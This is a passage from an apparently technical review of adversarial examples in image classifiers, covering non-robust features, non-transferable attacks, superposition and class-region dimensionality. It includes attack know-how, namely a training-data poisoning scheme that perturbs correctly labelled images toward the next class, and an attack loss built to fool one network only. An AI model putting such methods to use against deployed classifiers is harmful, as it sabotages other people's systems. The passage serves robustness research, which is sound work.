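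The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs. If the test set has equally many images from each class, a network that always answers "dog" scores about 58%. The D_rand result is far above that, but the D_det result, 64%, is only six points above it. The D_det network is unlikely to have just learned that "dog" is a common answer, because every dog in its training set was given another label and at most about a tenth of the images can have been labelled "dog". But a network could reach 64% by recognising dogs and little else. The 43.7% on CIFAR-10 is more convincing because that dataset has equally many images in each class.

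All these accuracies were measured at the end of training, even where accuracy had been higher earlier. Ilyas and colleagues had no fair way to choose when to stop training, because any images they held back for that purpose would have been mislabeled in the same way. To check that the results were not specific to one test set, they also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble the original test images. The network trained on D_rand scored 55% and the one trained on D_det scored 44%.

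Other researchers soon reproduced the main result. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Preetum Nakkiran repeated the D_det experiment with both L2 and L-infinity attacks, and that Gabriel Goh repeated D_det and D_rand with L2 attacks. Both had been sceptical at first. Nakkiran found the effect easy to produce under many settings. He also trained networks on the published D_R images and found that they seemed fairly robust. No commenter reported a failed replication, but some proposed other ways a network could learn from such images, including leakage of robust features and a form of copying from the source network.

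### Which association the networks learned

The 43.7% figure doesn't show how the D_det network classified the photographs it got wrong. It may have labeled a real dog "frog", as the dog images in its training set were labeled, or it may have given some unrelated answer. To distinguish these cases, Ilyas and colleagues tested the network again with shifted labels, so that "frog" counted as the correct answer for a dog.

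They also repeated the experiments with an adversarially trained source network. An attack with this budget usually fails to change such a network's prediction, so the perturbation should contain few non-robust features of the target class. If those features are what the new network learns from, its accuracy on the true labels should fall sharply.

| Source network | D_rand, true labels | D_det, true labels | D_det, shifted labels |
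|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

With a robust source network, the accuracy of the new network trained on D_det fell to 5.8% on true labels, below chance, while 65.5% of its answers matched the shifted labels. It had mostly learned to call dogs "frogs", as a person would after studying the same images. With an ordinary source network, 43.7% of the answers matched the true labels and 16.2% matched the shifted ones. The procedure and the labels were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the perturbations.

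Engstrom and colleagues use this comparison to argue against the suggestion that PGD adds only a small trace of non-robust features. They reason that if the trace were small, the new network would still rely mostly on the visible shapes, because these also predict the training labels.

When the source network was robust, training on D_rand still gave 25.2% accuracy on true labels, well above the 10% expected by chance. Leakage of robust features would explain this, and would also fit the below-chance accuracy on D_det. The accuracy curves differed too, because with a robust source network, accuracy on real photographs declined during training. The final figures therefore understate the trained networks' peak accuracy.

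Engstrom and colleagues conclude that networks can prefer non-robust features to robust ones "in natural settings", but the D_det images are not quite a natural setting. The attack takes 100 steps to make the source network as confident as possible in the target class, so the added patterns may be stronger evidence for "frog" than the faint textures of an ordinary frog photograph. The new network's preference shows that it can learn such patterns even when equally predictive visible shapes are available. It does not show how much weight an ordinary network gives to each on an ordinary photograph, and the 43.7% does not measure the share of normal accuracy that comes from non-robust features.

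The experiment is also weaker evidence that robust and non-robust features are unrelated. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) tested a classifier for which only non-robust features were useful on images in which only robust features were useful. The classifier scored well above chance, which it should not have done if the two kinds of feature had nothing in common. The paper argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones, even though the perturbations look meaningless. On this view, the pattern added to the image of a dog could be a faint or distorted trace of something people would recognise in a frog.

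The choice of source network affects the result even without adversarial training. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020) repeated the perturb-and-relabel procedure with source networks trained for different numbers of epochs (passes through the training data). The new network's accuracy changed with how long the source network had trained. Since the photographs were the same throughout, the perturbations depend on what the source network has learned as well as on what the photographs contain. This is compatible with the claim that the useful patterns exist in the data, but a single accuracy figure cannot measure how many there are.

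### Five architectures and transferred attacks

The D_det images can also be used to test whether adversarial examples transfer because networks share non-robust features. If so, an architecture that readily learns the source network's non-robust features should do well when trained on D_det and should also be easy to fool with attacks made against the source network.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this prediction with five architectures: VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50. The source network was a ResNet-50. They took two measurements for each architecture, from separately trained networks.

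- They trained one network on the D_det images and measured its accuracy on the original test set.
- They trained another in the ordinary way on the original images and measured how often adversarial examples made against the source network fooled it.

Architectures that learned more from D_det were also fooled more often by transferred attacks. Accuracies ranged from about 25% to 50%, and transfer rates from about 60% to 100%. The pattern held when Ilyas and colleagues counted a transfer as successful only if the second network gave the exact label the attacker had chosen. This stricter count matters because a network can misclassify a perturbed image for many reasons but is less likely to give the attacker's label by accident.

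Nakkiran built a dataset at the other extreme, using perturbations designed not to transfer, and new networks failed to learn from it. When Engstrom and colleagues added it to the plot, it fell on the same trend line.

The correlation is consistent with shared non-robust features, but five architectures are a small sample, and one of them has the same design as the source network, a ResNet-50. General similarity to that network could raise both numbers, because an architecture that processes images in much the same way might learn more easily from its perturbations and also share more of its weaknesses, including some with no predictive value. Similarity alone would not explain the accuracy on real photographs, which requires patterns that predict the labels, but it could account for some of the transfer. The experiment does not separate this effect from that of shared non-robust features.

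## The view that some adversarial examples are flaws of the classifier

Nakkiran, then at Harvard and OpenAI, repeated the mislabelled-image experiment and accepted its result, but objected to many readers' conclusion that adversarial examples are features and therefore not bugs. He argued that both kinds exist and that the attack method determines which kind a researcher finds. Standard PGD produces perturbations that contain useful patterns. A modified attack produces perturbations that fool one network and have no apparent predictive value, and it succeeds on almost every image.

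Nakkiran derived a way of sabotaging training from the original result. In the shifted-label dataset, a network learns to connect the pattern added to each image with that image's label. If a saboteur perturbed every training image towards the next class but left the labels correct, the network should learn to connect each class's pattern with the label of the class before it. It would then classify real cats as birds and real dogs as deer. From the 2019 figures, Nakkiran inferred that the network would misclassify 43.7% of test photographs in this way, even though every training image would look normal and have the right label.

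### An attack that fools only one network

Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify a dog as an airplane. Photographs of airplanes usually have a blue background, so following the gradient towards "airplane" may make the dog image slightly bluer. The perturbation then contains a real clue about airplanes, whether or not the attack needed it. Nakkiran pictured the gradient as the sum of two parts, one that moves the image towards real photographs of the target class and one that moves it in a more or less random direction, away from anything that looks like a real photograph. PGD follows both parts, and he wanted an attack that follows only the random one.

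His method relies on other networks to detect the useful part. If a step adds a pattern that really does predict "airplane", separately trained networks will probably respond to it too. He therefore trained ten more networks on the same task from different random starting weights, and had the attack minimise

L(f, x, target class) + average over i of L(f_i, x, true class),

where L is the loss, f is the network under attack and f_1 to f_10 are the other ten. Lowering the first term pushes f towards "airplane", and lowering the second keeps the other ten on "dog". The rest is ordinary PGD, with ten steps. The budget was 8/255 in L-infinity, or 2.5 in L2. (Nakkiran also considered subtracting the ensemble's own gradient towards the target class. That worked well for small budgets, but the loss above was easier to optimise for larger ones.)

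All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. To measure transfer, he trained a new ResNet-18 that had not been used in the attack and counted how often it gave the label the attacker had chosen.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| L-infinity, Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| L2, PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| L2, Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% |

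A network that misclassifies 5% of ordinary photographs, with its errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, gives any particular wrong class about 0.6% of the time. A transfer rate of 0.8% therefore indicates almost no transfer. The attack was designed to avoid fooling ten particular networks, so its perturbations could still have fooled others. They almost never fooled the new network, even though it had the same architecture and training data as the one under attack.

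The evidence that bugs are common is that Nakkiran's attack found one within the budget for about 99% of images. Under L2, most images also have a transferable perturbation within the same budget. But his L2 budget of 2.5 is five times the 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, and he did not report whether the attack works at 0.5.

### Training on perturbations that do not transfer

Nakkiran then built shifted-label datasets with both attacks, trained new networks on them, and tested each network on unaltered photographs against both the true and the shifted labels.

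| Attack used to build the dataset | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L-infinity, Nakkiran's | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2, PGD | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, Nakkiran's | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With his perturbations, the new networks mostly learned to label dog-shaped things as "frogs". Ilyas and colleagues had seen the same result when they built the dataset from an adversarially trained network.

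A score of 2.5% does not prove that the perturbations contained nothing useful. The visible shapes predict the shifted labels almost perfectly, so a network could rely on the shapes and ignore a weaker useful pattern. Nakkiran's loss also rewards changes that make the other ten networks more confident that a dog image shows a dog. Any dog-like pattern the attack adds then appears in the training set under the label "frog", which would strengthen the wrong association between dog-like patterns and that label.

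Random labels avoid both problems because the original class has no connection with the assigned label. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) ran this version with Nakkiran's attack on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Accuracy on real photographs was 62.0% with ordinary PGD and 11.3% with Nakkiran's attack, where chance is 10%. With shifted labels, the accuracies were 33.4% and 7.8%. The random-label result is the better evidence that Nakkiran's perturbations contain almost nothing a new network can use.

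Crawford and colleagues also found that these perturbations are fragile. They took adversarial examples from both attacks and applied the small random changes used in the network's training, such as flips, crops, slight rotations and shifts in colour. Ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, while the non-transferable ones kept it only 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time. Training with such changes encourages a network to use patterns that survive them, so these results would be expected if ordinary PGD alters patterns the network learned to use and Nakkiran's attack finds blind spots between them.

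### A fragile network trained on robust data

Nakkiran's other argument uses an artificial dataset that, he says, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either all white (every pixel +1) or all black (every pixel −1). Every pixel then gets a random change of up to 0.1 in either direction, and a random 10% of the images get the wrong label.

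A linear rule, such as checking whether the average pixel is above zero, always identifies the colour. It withstands any L-infinity attack of up to 0.9, because a white pixel starts at 0.9 or higher. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced 99.9% of the training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01, ninety times smaller than the linear rule can withstand, was enough to change the network's answer on almost every test image.

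Both kinds of noise are necessary. Without wrong labels, the network would only need to learn the colour. Without pixel noise, all the white images would be identical, so no network could classify some of them as "white" and others as "black". With both, the network can memorise the wrong labels by using the random pixel changes to tell individual images apart. To do this, its output must change very quickly over short distances. A white image and a black one are about 111 apart in L2 distance, but two white images are only about 4.5 apart, and the network has to fit a boundary between them whenever their labels differ.

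The timing supports this explanation. After one pass through the training data, the network had learned the colour rule and was robust. It became fragile later, as it fitted the remaining labels. The pixel patterns it memorised do not help predict the labels of new images, so this vulnerability is a bug in the sense used here. Stopping training early would have prevented it.

How far this applies to photographs depends on how many of their labels are wrong and what kind of errors they are. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved that fitting label noise causes adversarial vulnerability for any data distribution, not just for squares. They also gave evidence that uniformly random errors, like the ones Nakkiran added, do more harm than the labelling errors typical of real datasets. The squares therefore show that overfitting alone can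 cause vulnerability, but it probably accounts for a smaller share of the vulnerability in a dataset like CIFAR-10.

### Whether the 2019 definition is vacuous

Nakkiran considered Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, so he did not use it. He claimed that every data distribution has non-robust features under this definition, so one learns nothing about photographs by finding such features in them. He also claimed that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data, so whether a dataset's useful features count as robust depends on which functions a classifier can compute.

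We can check this with the squares. Let f be +1 for a mostly white image and −1 for a mostly black one. Its usefulness is 0.8, because 10% of the labels are wrong, and it stays at 0.8 under any attack of up to 0.9. Now define a second feature g that equals f if every pixel is between 0.9 and 1.1 in absolute value, and −f otherwise.

Every pixel in the dataset is inside the range, so f and g are equal on every image and g also has a usefulness of 0.8. But each image has 3,072 pixels, and at least one is almost certain to be within 0.01 of the edge of the range. An attacker who shifts the pixels by 0.01 pushes that pixel out of the range and reverses g. The attacker does this only to the correctly labelled images, so the usefulness of g under attack is −1. By the 2019 definition, g is a useful non-robust feature of the dataset, even though the dataset was built to have none.

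The same construction works for any dataset in which something predicts the label. If the data leave no gaps, g can differ from f on a dense set of points with total probability zero. Nakkiran is therefore right about the definition. Practically every dataset "contains" useful non-robust features, so saying that a dataset contains them explains nothing by itself.

Ilyas and colleagues need the stronger claim that ordinary networks learn such features from photographs and that attacks reverse them. That claim could have turned out false. They defended it in response to Goh, who had found a less contrived problem with the definition. Suppose a robust feature has a usefulness of 0.8 and an attacker can shift it by 0.1, while an unrelated, useless feature can be shifted by 10. Their sum, rescaled to variance 1, has a usefulness of 0.57, which falls to about −6.6 under attack. The sum counts as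 useful and non-robust, although the attack hardly affects its useful part.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that the shifted-label experiment rules this case out. If the source network relied on such a mixture, the attack would reverse only the useless part. The useful part would still indicate the original class, so a new network would learn to associate it with the wrong class and fail on real photographs. In the experiment, the new network scored 43.7% on real photographs.

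The reply also works against g, with one more step. In a shifted-label version of the squares, an attack on g would produce white images with one pixel out of range and the label "black". A new network that somehow learned g from these images would do well on unaltered squares. But the simpler rule "white images are called black" fits the training set equally well, and the set contains no unaltered images, so nothing in training would lead the network to reverse its answer on them. It would almost certainly learn the simpler rule and score near zero on unaltered squares.

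The experiment therefore gives the claim content that the definition lacks. Goh called it an open problem to find a short definition that separates real non-robust features from contaminated ones. In 2026, Crawford and colleagues still used the 2019 definition, and in practice they identified features by checking whether other networks of the same design responded to a perturbation. This is workable, but the answer depends on the choice of networks, a dependence Nakkiran had complained about.

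### The reply, and whether networks prefer non-robust features

Engstrom and colleagues accepted that such bugs exist. They described the squares as a neat demonstration of earlier theoretical work on overfitting. They also counted them as support for their view that the data matter, since the same network does not become vulnerable when trained without label noise or overfitting. That is fair, because the wrong labels are in the training data. But those labels are not a pattern that helps to classify new images, so the example does not support the claim about useful features.

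They also took the perturbations' failure to transfer as evidence that shared features explain transfer, since the same perturbations were useless for training. This evidence is real but limited, because the second term of his attack's loss penalises anything the other networks respond to, whatever the reason, and so removes both transfer and useful patterns.

They did object to his description of PGD as "leaking" features of the target class. They argued that their own network did not rely mostly on visible shapes, because it matched the true labels more often than the shifted ones (43.7% against 16.2%).

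Nakkiran's own PGD figures make this look less general. In his L2 version, the network scored 33.2% on true labels and 27.3% on shifted ones, a much narrower lead. In his L-infinity version the order was reversed, with 23.7% on true labels and 40.4% on shifted ones. By the reasoning in the reply, a small leak should produce a result like the L-infinity one. Even there, PGD added something useful, because a network that had learned only from shapes would have scored close to the 2.5% that his own attack produced.

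The budgets may partly explain the difference. His L2 budget was 2.5 against 0.5, and an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an L2 length of up to about 1.7. The larger budget went with worse results for the true labels, although one might expect it to help them by giving the attack more room to add patterns from the target class. He also used 10 attack steps where Ilyas and colleagues used 100, and a ResNet-18 instead of a ResNet-50, so the comparison cannot isolate a cause. Networks sometimes rely more on the added patterns than on visible shapes, but these results do not establish that they generally do.

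### How often ordinary attacks find bugs

Neither side in 2019 measured what share of ordinary adversarial examples are bugs. Crawford and colleagues tried to do so using an ensemble of four networks trained the same way as the one under attack. For each successful PGD example, they measured how much the perturbation changed the ensemble's output and divided this by the typical difference between real images of the two classes. A score of 1 means the output changed as much as it would between, for example, a real dog and a real frog. A score near 0 means the perturbation affected only the attacked network, which they took as the sign of a bug.

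They also tested networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. They had noticed the loss around bugs forms a narrow, steep dip, while the loss around other adversarial examples is about as smooth as around real images. SAM might therefore remove bugs in particular. The table shows results for L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10.

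| Budget | Ordinary training: accuracy under attack | Ordinary training: successful attacks scoring below 0.1 | SAM: accuracy under attack | SAM: successful attacks scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Nakkiran's statement that standard PGD finds features holds at 8/255, the budget he used, but at 1/255 most successful attacks on the ordinary network look like bugs. The score probably overstates the share of bugs somewhat, because an attack that small succeeds mainly on images already close to the boundary. For such an image, a slight change to a feature that all the networks share could change one network's prediction while barely affecting the others' outputs. Crawford and colleagues think that the two kinds of attack probably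 lie on a continuum.

The SAM results are directly relevant to the claim that fixing bugs would leave networks vulnerable. SAM cut the share of apparent bugs by more than half at 1/255 and 3/255. Accuracy under attack rose by about 13 points at 1/255, by only 4 points at 3/255, and not at all at 5/255. SAM also did not make the shared features harder to change. The average L2 perturbation needed to change them was 0.38 with or without SAM, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

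## The view that the cause lies in how networks represent features

The 2019 debate was about whether the pattern an attacker adds to an image predicts the label. Neither side explained how a network turns a change too faint to see into a confident wrong answer. Since 2022, several researchers have looked for that explanation in the network's internal representation. Most point to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another.

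Ilyas and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. Researchers who study superposition instead use the word for a direction in a layer's activations (the list of numbers the layer outputs). The further the activations extend along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Such a feature might represent fur or a curved edge. It need not predict any label, and a useful feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues may combine many of these directions.

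### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three features. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so the layer spreads the three evenly, 120° apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

If the features are present with strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer outputs a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃. The next layer reads feature 1 back by taking the dot product of this output with f₁. Any two of the three directions have a dot product of −0.5, so

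readout of feature 1 = a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃.

The last two terms are interference. Networks usually apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and this hides much of it.

| Strengths of the three features | Readouts | Readouts after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.6, −0.3, −0.3 | 0.6, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the layer recovers it exactly, but when two are present, it outputs both at half strength. Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most inputs. In the attack in the third row, the attacker leaves feature 1 unchanged and adds a little of features 2 and 3. The readout of feature 1 falls by 40%, and the network detects neither of the features that changed.

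The effect grows with the number of features. If 100 directions are spread evenly in 20 dimensions, a typical pair has a dot product of about ±0.2. To target one feature, an attacker can change each of the other 99 by 0.05, in whichever direction raises the target's readout. Together these changes raise it by 99 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 1, which is enough to make an absent feature appear fully present. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation uses the same arithmetic, with pixels instead of features.

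Gorton and Lewis add that a network can learn to subtract a small constant from each readout, which removes the low level of interference that ordinary inputs cause. An attacker can coordinate the interference so that it exceeds this constant. The attacker can repeat this at each layer, because the false readings from one layer are the inputs to the next.

### The first evidence and the objections to it

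*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, connected this interference to adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress a list of feature strengths into a shorter list and rebuild the original. Because they had chosen the features, they could see how each network arranged them. They controlled superposition by changing how sparse the features were, since a network that rarely receives two features together loses little by overlapping them. As superposition formed, vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues inferred that a robust network would have to give up superposition, represent fewer features and so perform worse. They also acknowledged compelling explanations of adversarial examples that do not involve superposition.

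Critics raised several objections in 2023. The most general was that the result is a correlation and has an obvious confounder. When a network represents more features, an attacker has more features to exploit, so the network could be more vulnerable even if the features did not interfere with each other.

Another objection concerned how Elhage and colleagues calculated features per dimension. They added up the squared weights and divided by the number of dimensions. In an ordinary ReLU network without added constants, doubling a layer's weights quadruples this number but leaves every predicted class the same. A defender replied that the toy networks use the same weights to compress the list and to rebuild it, so doubling them would spoil the reconstruction. This answers the objection for the toy networks, but both sides agreed that the measure does not carry over to other models.

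The critics' main argument compared network shapes. If narrow layers force more superposition, a deep, narrow network should be easier to fool than a shallow, wide one with the same accuracy and number of weights, but Huang and colleagues had found the opposite in 2022. Defenders of the view replied that two networks with the same features and the same number of neurons should have similar amounts of superposition, whatever their shape. The critics answered that each layer must carry the information about an image, so a narrow layer carries more of it per neuron. The two sides disagree about whether to count superposition layer by layer or over the whole network, and the 2022 superposition experiments cannot settle this because they used a single compressed layer.

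### Changing superposition, and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis tested the link in both directions. They used toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers, and an attack that could change each input by up to 10% of the average input length.

The study varied superposition by training 30 networks on data in which the share of features present in each input ranged from 100% down to 10%. Vulnerability rose with superposition. With an attack modeled on the 2022 one, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. With the study's own stronger attack, vulnerability dipped clearly once, where the networks arranged their features in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions.

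To change robustness, they trained a second set of networks on the same range of data, with half the loss coming from attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In the networks they compared directly, the average interference between features was about twice as high after ordinary training as after adversarial training.

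The second experiment rules out sparsity as the whole explanation, because both networks in each pair were trained on the same kind of data. It does not remove the confounder raised in 2023, because every network had 20 hidden units, so a network with more features per dimension also had more features in total.

For a realistic network, Gorton and Lewis used four ResNet18 models that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, one normally and three adversarially, with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they measured superposition indirectly by training sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Activations should be harder to rebuild when the layer has more features and packs them more densely. At each sparsity level they tried, the autoencoders rebuilt the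 activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

Gorton and Lewis could not think of anything other than reduced superposition that would lower the error in reconstructing a network's activations. The error could also be lower because a robust network's activations vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if no features overlapped.

The average number of dictionary directions active in the last stage of the network was 126 for clean images and 351 for images attacked with PGD, as one would expect if the attack worked by activating many interfering features. But a one-step gradient attack raised the average only to 128, so not every attack has this effect.

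In ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis changed robustness and saw their measure of superposition change, but they had no way to change superposition in a real network and see whether robustness changed too. They accept that superposition may not be the only cause and that they cannot say how much it contributes.

### Separating packing from the number of features

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task that controls for the confounder. Each input is a list of numbers divided into k groups, one for each class, and the correct class is the group with the largest sum. The network compresses the input into m numbers and uses those to compute a score for each class. Because the rule is known, the researchers could recompute the correct class after every perturbation. They counted an attack as successful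 only if the correct class had stayed the same.

When the middle layer's width, m, was smaller than the number of classes, k, the class directions had to overlap, and attacks succeeded. When m equalled k, the network placed every class direction at right angles to the rest, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any budget tested. The number of classes was the same in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of packing the directions into fewer dimensions. In another test, one class's direction was forced to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs unchanged.

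Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. The task could not have shown more than that, because non-robust features could not play a role in it. Every number in the input counts towards the correct answer by definition, so no faint pattern can predict the label without being part of what defines it.

They also derived the strongest attack from class j to class k. If W is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_j and w_k are the directions from which the network reads the two scores, the best perturbation is proportional to

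Wᵀ(w_k − w_j).

The perturbations that PGD found closely matched this formula, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97. Some agreement is expected, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and PGD follows gradients whatever the cause of the vulnerability.

The more realistic test used vision transformers (networks that process an image as a grid of patches) trained on CIFAR-10 and three other datasets. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the final scores. From the final weights alone, they predicted how an attack that makes the network classify a truck as a car should affect the scores of the eight other classes. One such attack also pushed the image towards "ship" and away from "horse", as predicted. Over all successful attacks on CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89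 when the inserted layer had two dimensions, 0.59 with five and 0.16 with ten.

The two-dimensional network classified only 59% of clean images correctly, against 89% for the ten-dimensional one, although the researchers report the same trend in interference for ResNet-50s that lost less accuracy. The correlation of 0.16 matters more for the general claim, because it shows that with as many dimensions as classes, interference between the class directions predicted little about the attacks, which still succeeded. Networks without an inserted layer gave similar results. Under weak weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the activations varied mainly along 29 directions and the correlation was 0.14. Under the strongest weight decay, they varied mainly along 6 and the correlation was 0.79. Features may also interfere in earlier layers, but Stevinson and colleagues have only preliminary results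 for those layers.

### Adversarial training that increases superposition

If superposition causes the vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this prediction with a new measure, because features per dimension requires the true features and changes with the scale of the weights. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer, calculate each dictionary direction's share p of the total activation, and compute

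effective features = exp(−Σ p · ln p).

Four directions with equal shares of the activation count as 4 effective features. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the four count as about 1.2. Dividing the number of effective features by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. In toy models where the true degree was known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

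The effect of adversarial training depended on how hard the task was for the size of the network. In two-class tasks on small greyscale images, the number of effective features as much as doubled, while with ten classes it fell by up to 60%. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deepest layers as much as quadrupled. Narrowing the network weakened this increase, which disappeared at a quarter of the normal width.

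These results can be reconciled with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet18 had the much harder task of distinguishing 1,000 classes, but they are difficult to reconcile with the idea that the amount of superposition determines how vulnerable a network is. The arrangement of the features may matter more than their number. Gorton and Lewis had suggested this because their robust toy networks were often more robust than their level of superposition implied. Stevinson and colleagues similarly argue that two networks can have the same degree of compression but different interference, and therefore different weaknesses. This explanation fits the evidence better, but it is harder to test because counting features can no longer refute it.

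The new measure depends on how well the autoencoder was trained, and Bereska and colleagues advise using it only to compare networks measured in the same way. They could not explain some results, such as feature counts that rose under mild adversarial training but fell below the starting level under stronger training.

### Dropping the non-robust features

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes a link between superposition and the 2019 account. In this proposal, an adversarially trained network loses its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to pack into the same space and superposition falls.

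The experiments use the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Elimadi counts a feature as dropped if the length of its direction is close to zero. At four levels of sparsity, the adversarially trained network dropped more features than the ordinary one, and the dropped features tended to be those that interfered most with the rest. But Elimadi chose these four levels because the difference was consistent there, so finding it at all four is not independent evidence.

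In the main experiment, Elimadi decided in advance which features would be non-robust, multiplying the strengths of 30 randomly chosen features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity. The ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels.

The match is perfect, but the set-up makes it likely. The attack budget was 10% of the average input length, or roughly 1 with these settings, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker could overwhelm any weak feature several times over. Dropping a weak feature also raises the squared loss very little, because an error in a feature 30 times smaller adds about 900 times less to it. The task has no labels, since the network only has to reproduce its input. "Non-robust" therefore means weak relative to the attack, whereas for Ilyas and colleagues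 a non-robust feature must also predict the correct class. Elimadi describes the construction as an approximation and names real networks as the next step.

If Elimadi's proposal is right, it weakens one of Gorton and Lewis's arguments. They took the fall in superposition under adversarial training as evidence that superposition contributes to vulnerability. On Elimadi's account, the network becomes robust by dropping fragile features, and the fall in superposition is a by-product. Superposition would then fall even if interference did not contribute to vulnerability.

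### The region a network assigns to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, also locate the cause in the network, but their account does not involve superposition. They study the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. People would recognise only a tiny part of this set as belonging to the class. This mismatch is the "misalignment" in the title.

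To sample the region for "cat", they start from an image of random noise, adjust the pixels step by step to raise the network's confidence in "cat", and stop once it passes 90%. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples span. The main estimate is the participation ratio,

(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. If the variance is equal in 3,072 directions, the ratio is 3,072. If it is equal in ten directions and zero in the rest, the ratio is 10.

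| Network | Numbers per image | Ratio for natural images of a class | Ratio for the network's region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |
| Standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |

A second estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20 dimensions for natural CIFAR-10 images and at least 500 for the standard network's region.

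CLIP is trained to match images with captions, so Salvatore and colleagues could define a region for any text as the set of images with a similarity of at least 0.6 to it. The region for "a photo of a bedroom" had about the same dimensionality as the region for a string of random letters, and samples from both looked like noise. The size of the region evidently has little to do with the concept, and may reflect how easily an attacker can steer CLIP's output towards any target. The threshold is also far above the 0.3 or so that real photographs typically reach with a simple caption, so these regions consist almost entirely of images produced by an optimiser.

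Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with so many dimensions fills most of the space, so every image lies close to it. They illustrate this with a region shaped like an ellipsoid with d dimensions, in a space of D dimensions where every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 in mean square, and the first term adds this up over the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. For D = 3,072, it is about 509 when d = 20 and only 2 when d = 3,060. The second term covers points that lie beyond the ellipsoid's edge. With the radii that Salvatore and colleagues chose, the total falls from about 500 to about 50 as d rises to 3,072. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance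 of about 7, four times the largest possible perturbation at 8/255. The model therefore explains why more dimensions bring the region closer, but not why adversarial perturbations are as small as they are.

A comparison of 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, whose accuracy under attack ranged from zero to over 70%, tested the argument on real networks. The more robust networks had regions with fewer dimensions, and those regions were further from random starting points, although none of the networks had been trained to reduce the number of dimensions. But the relation is loose in places. One network with 43% accuracy under attack still had a ratio of about 3,016 for "frog" and 1,397 for "dog". In a network with 71% accuracy under attack, the regions for "deer", "dog" and "horse" had ratios between 80 and 140, and some samples from them were recognisable pictures of those animals.

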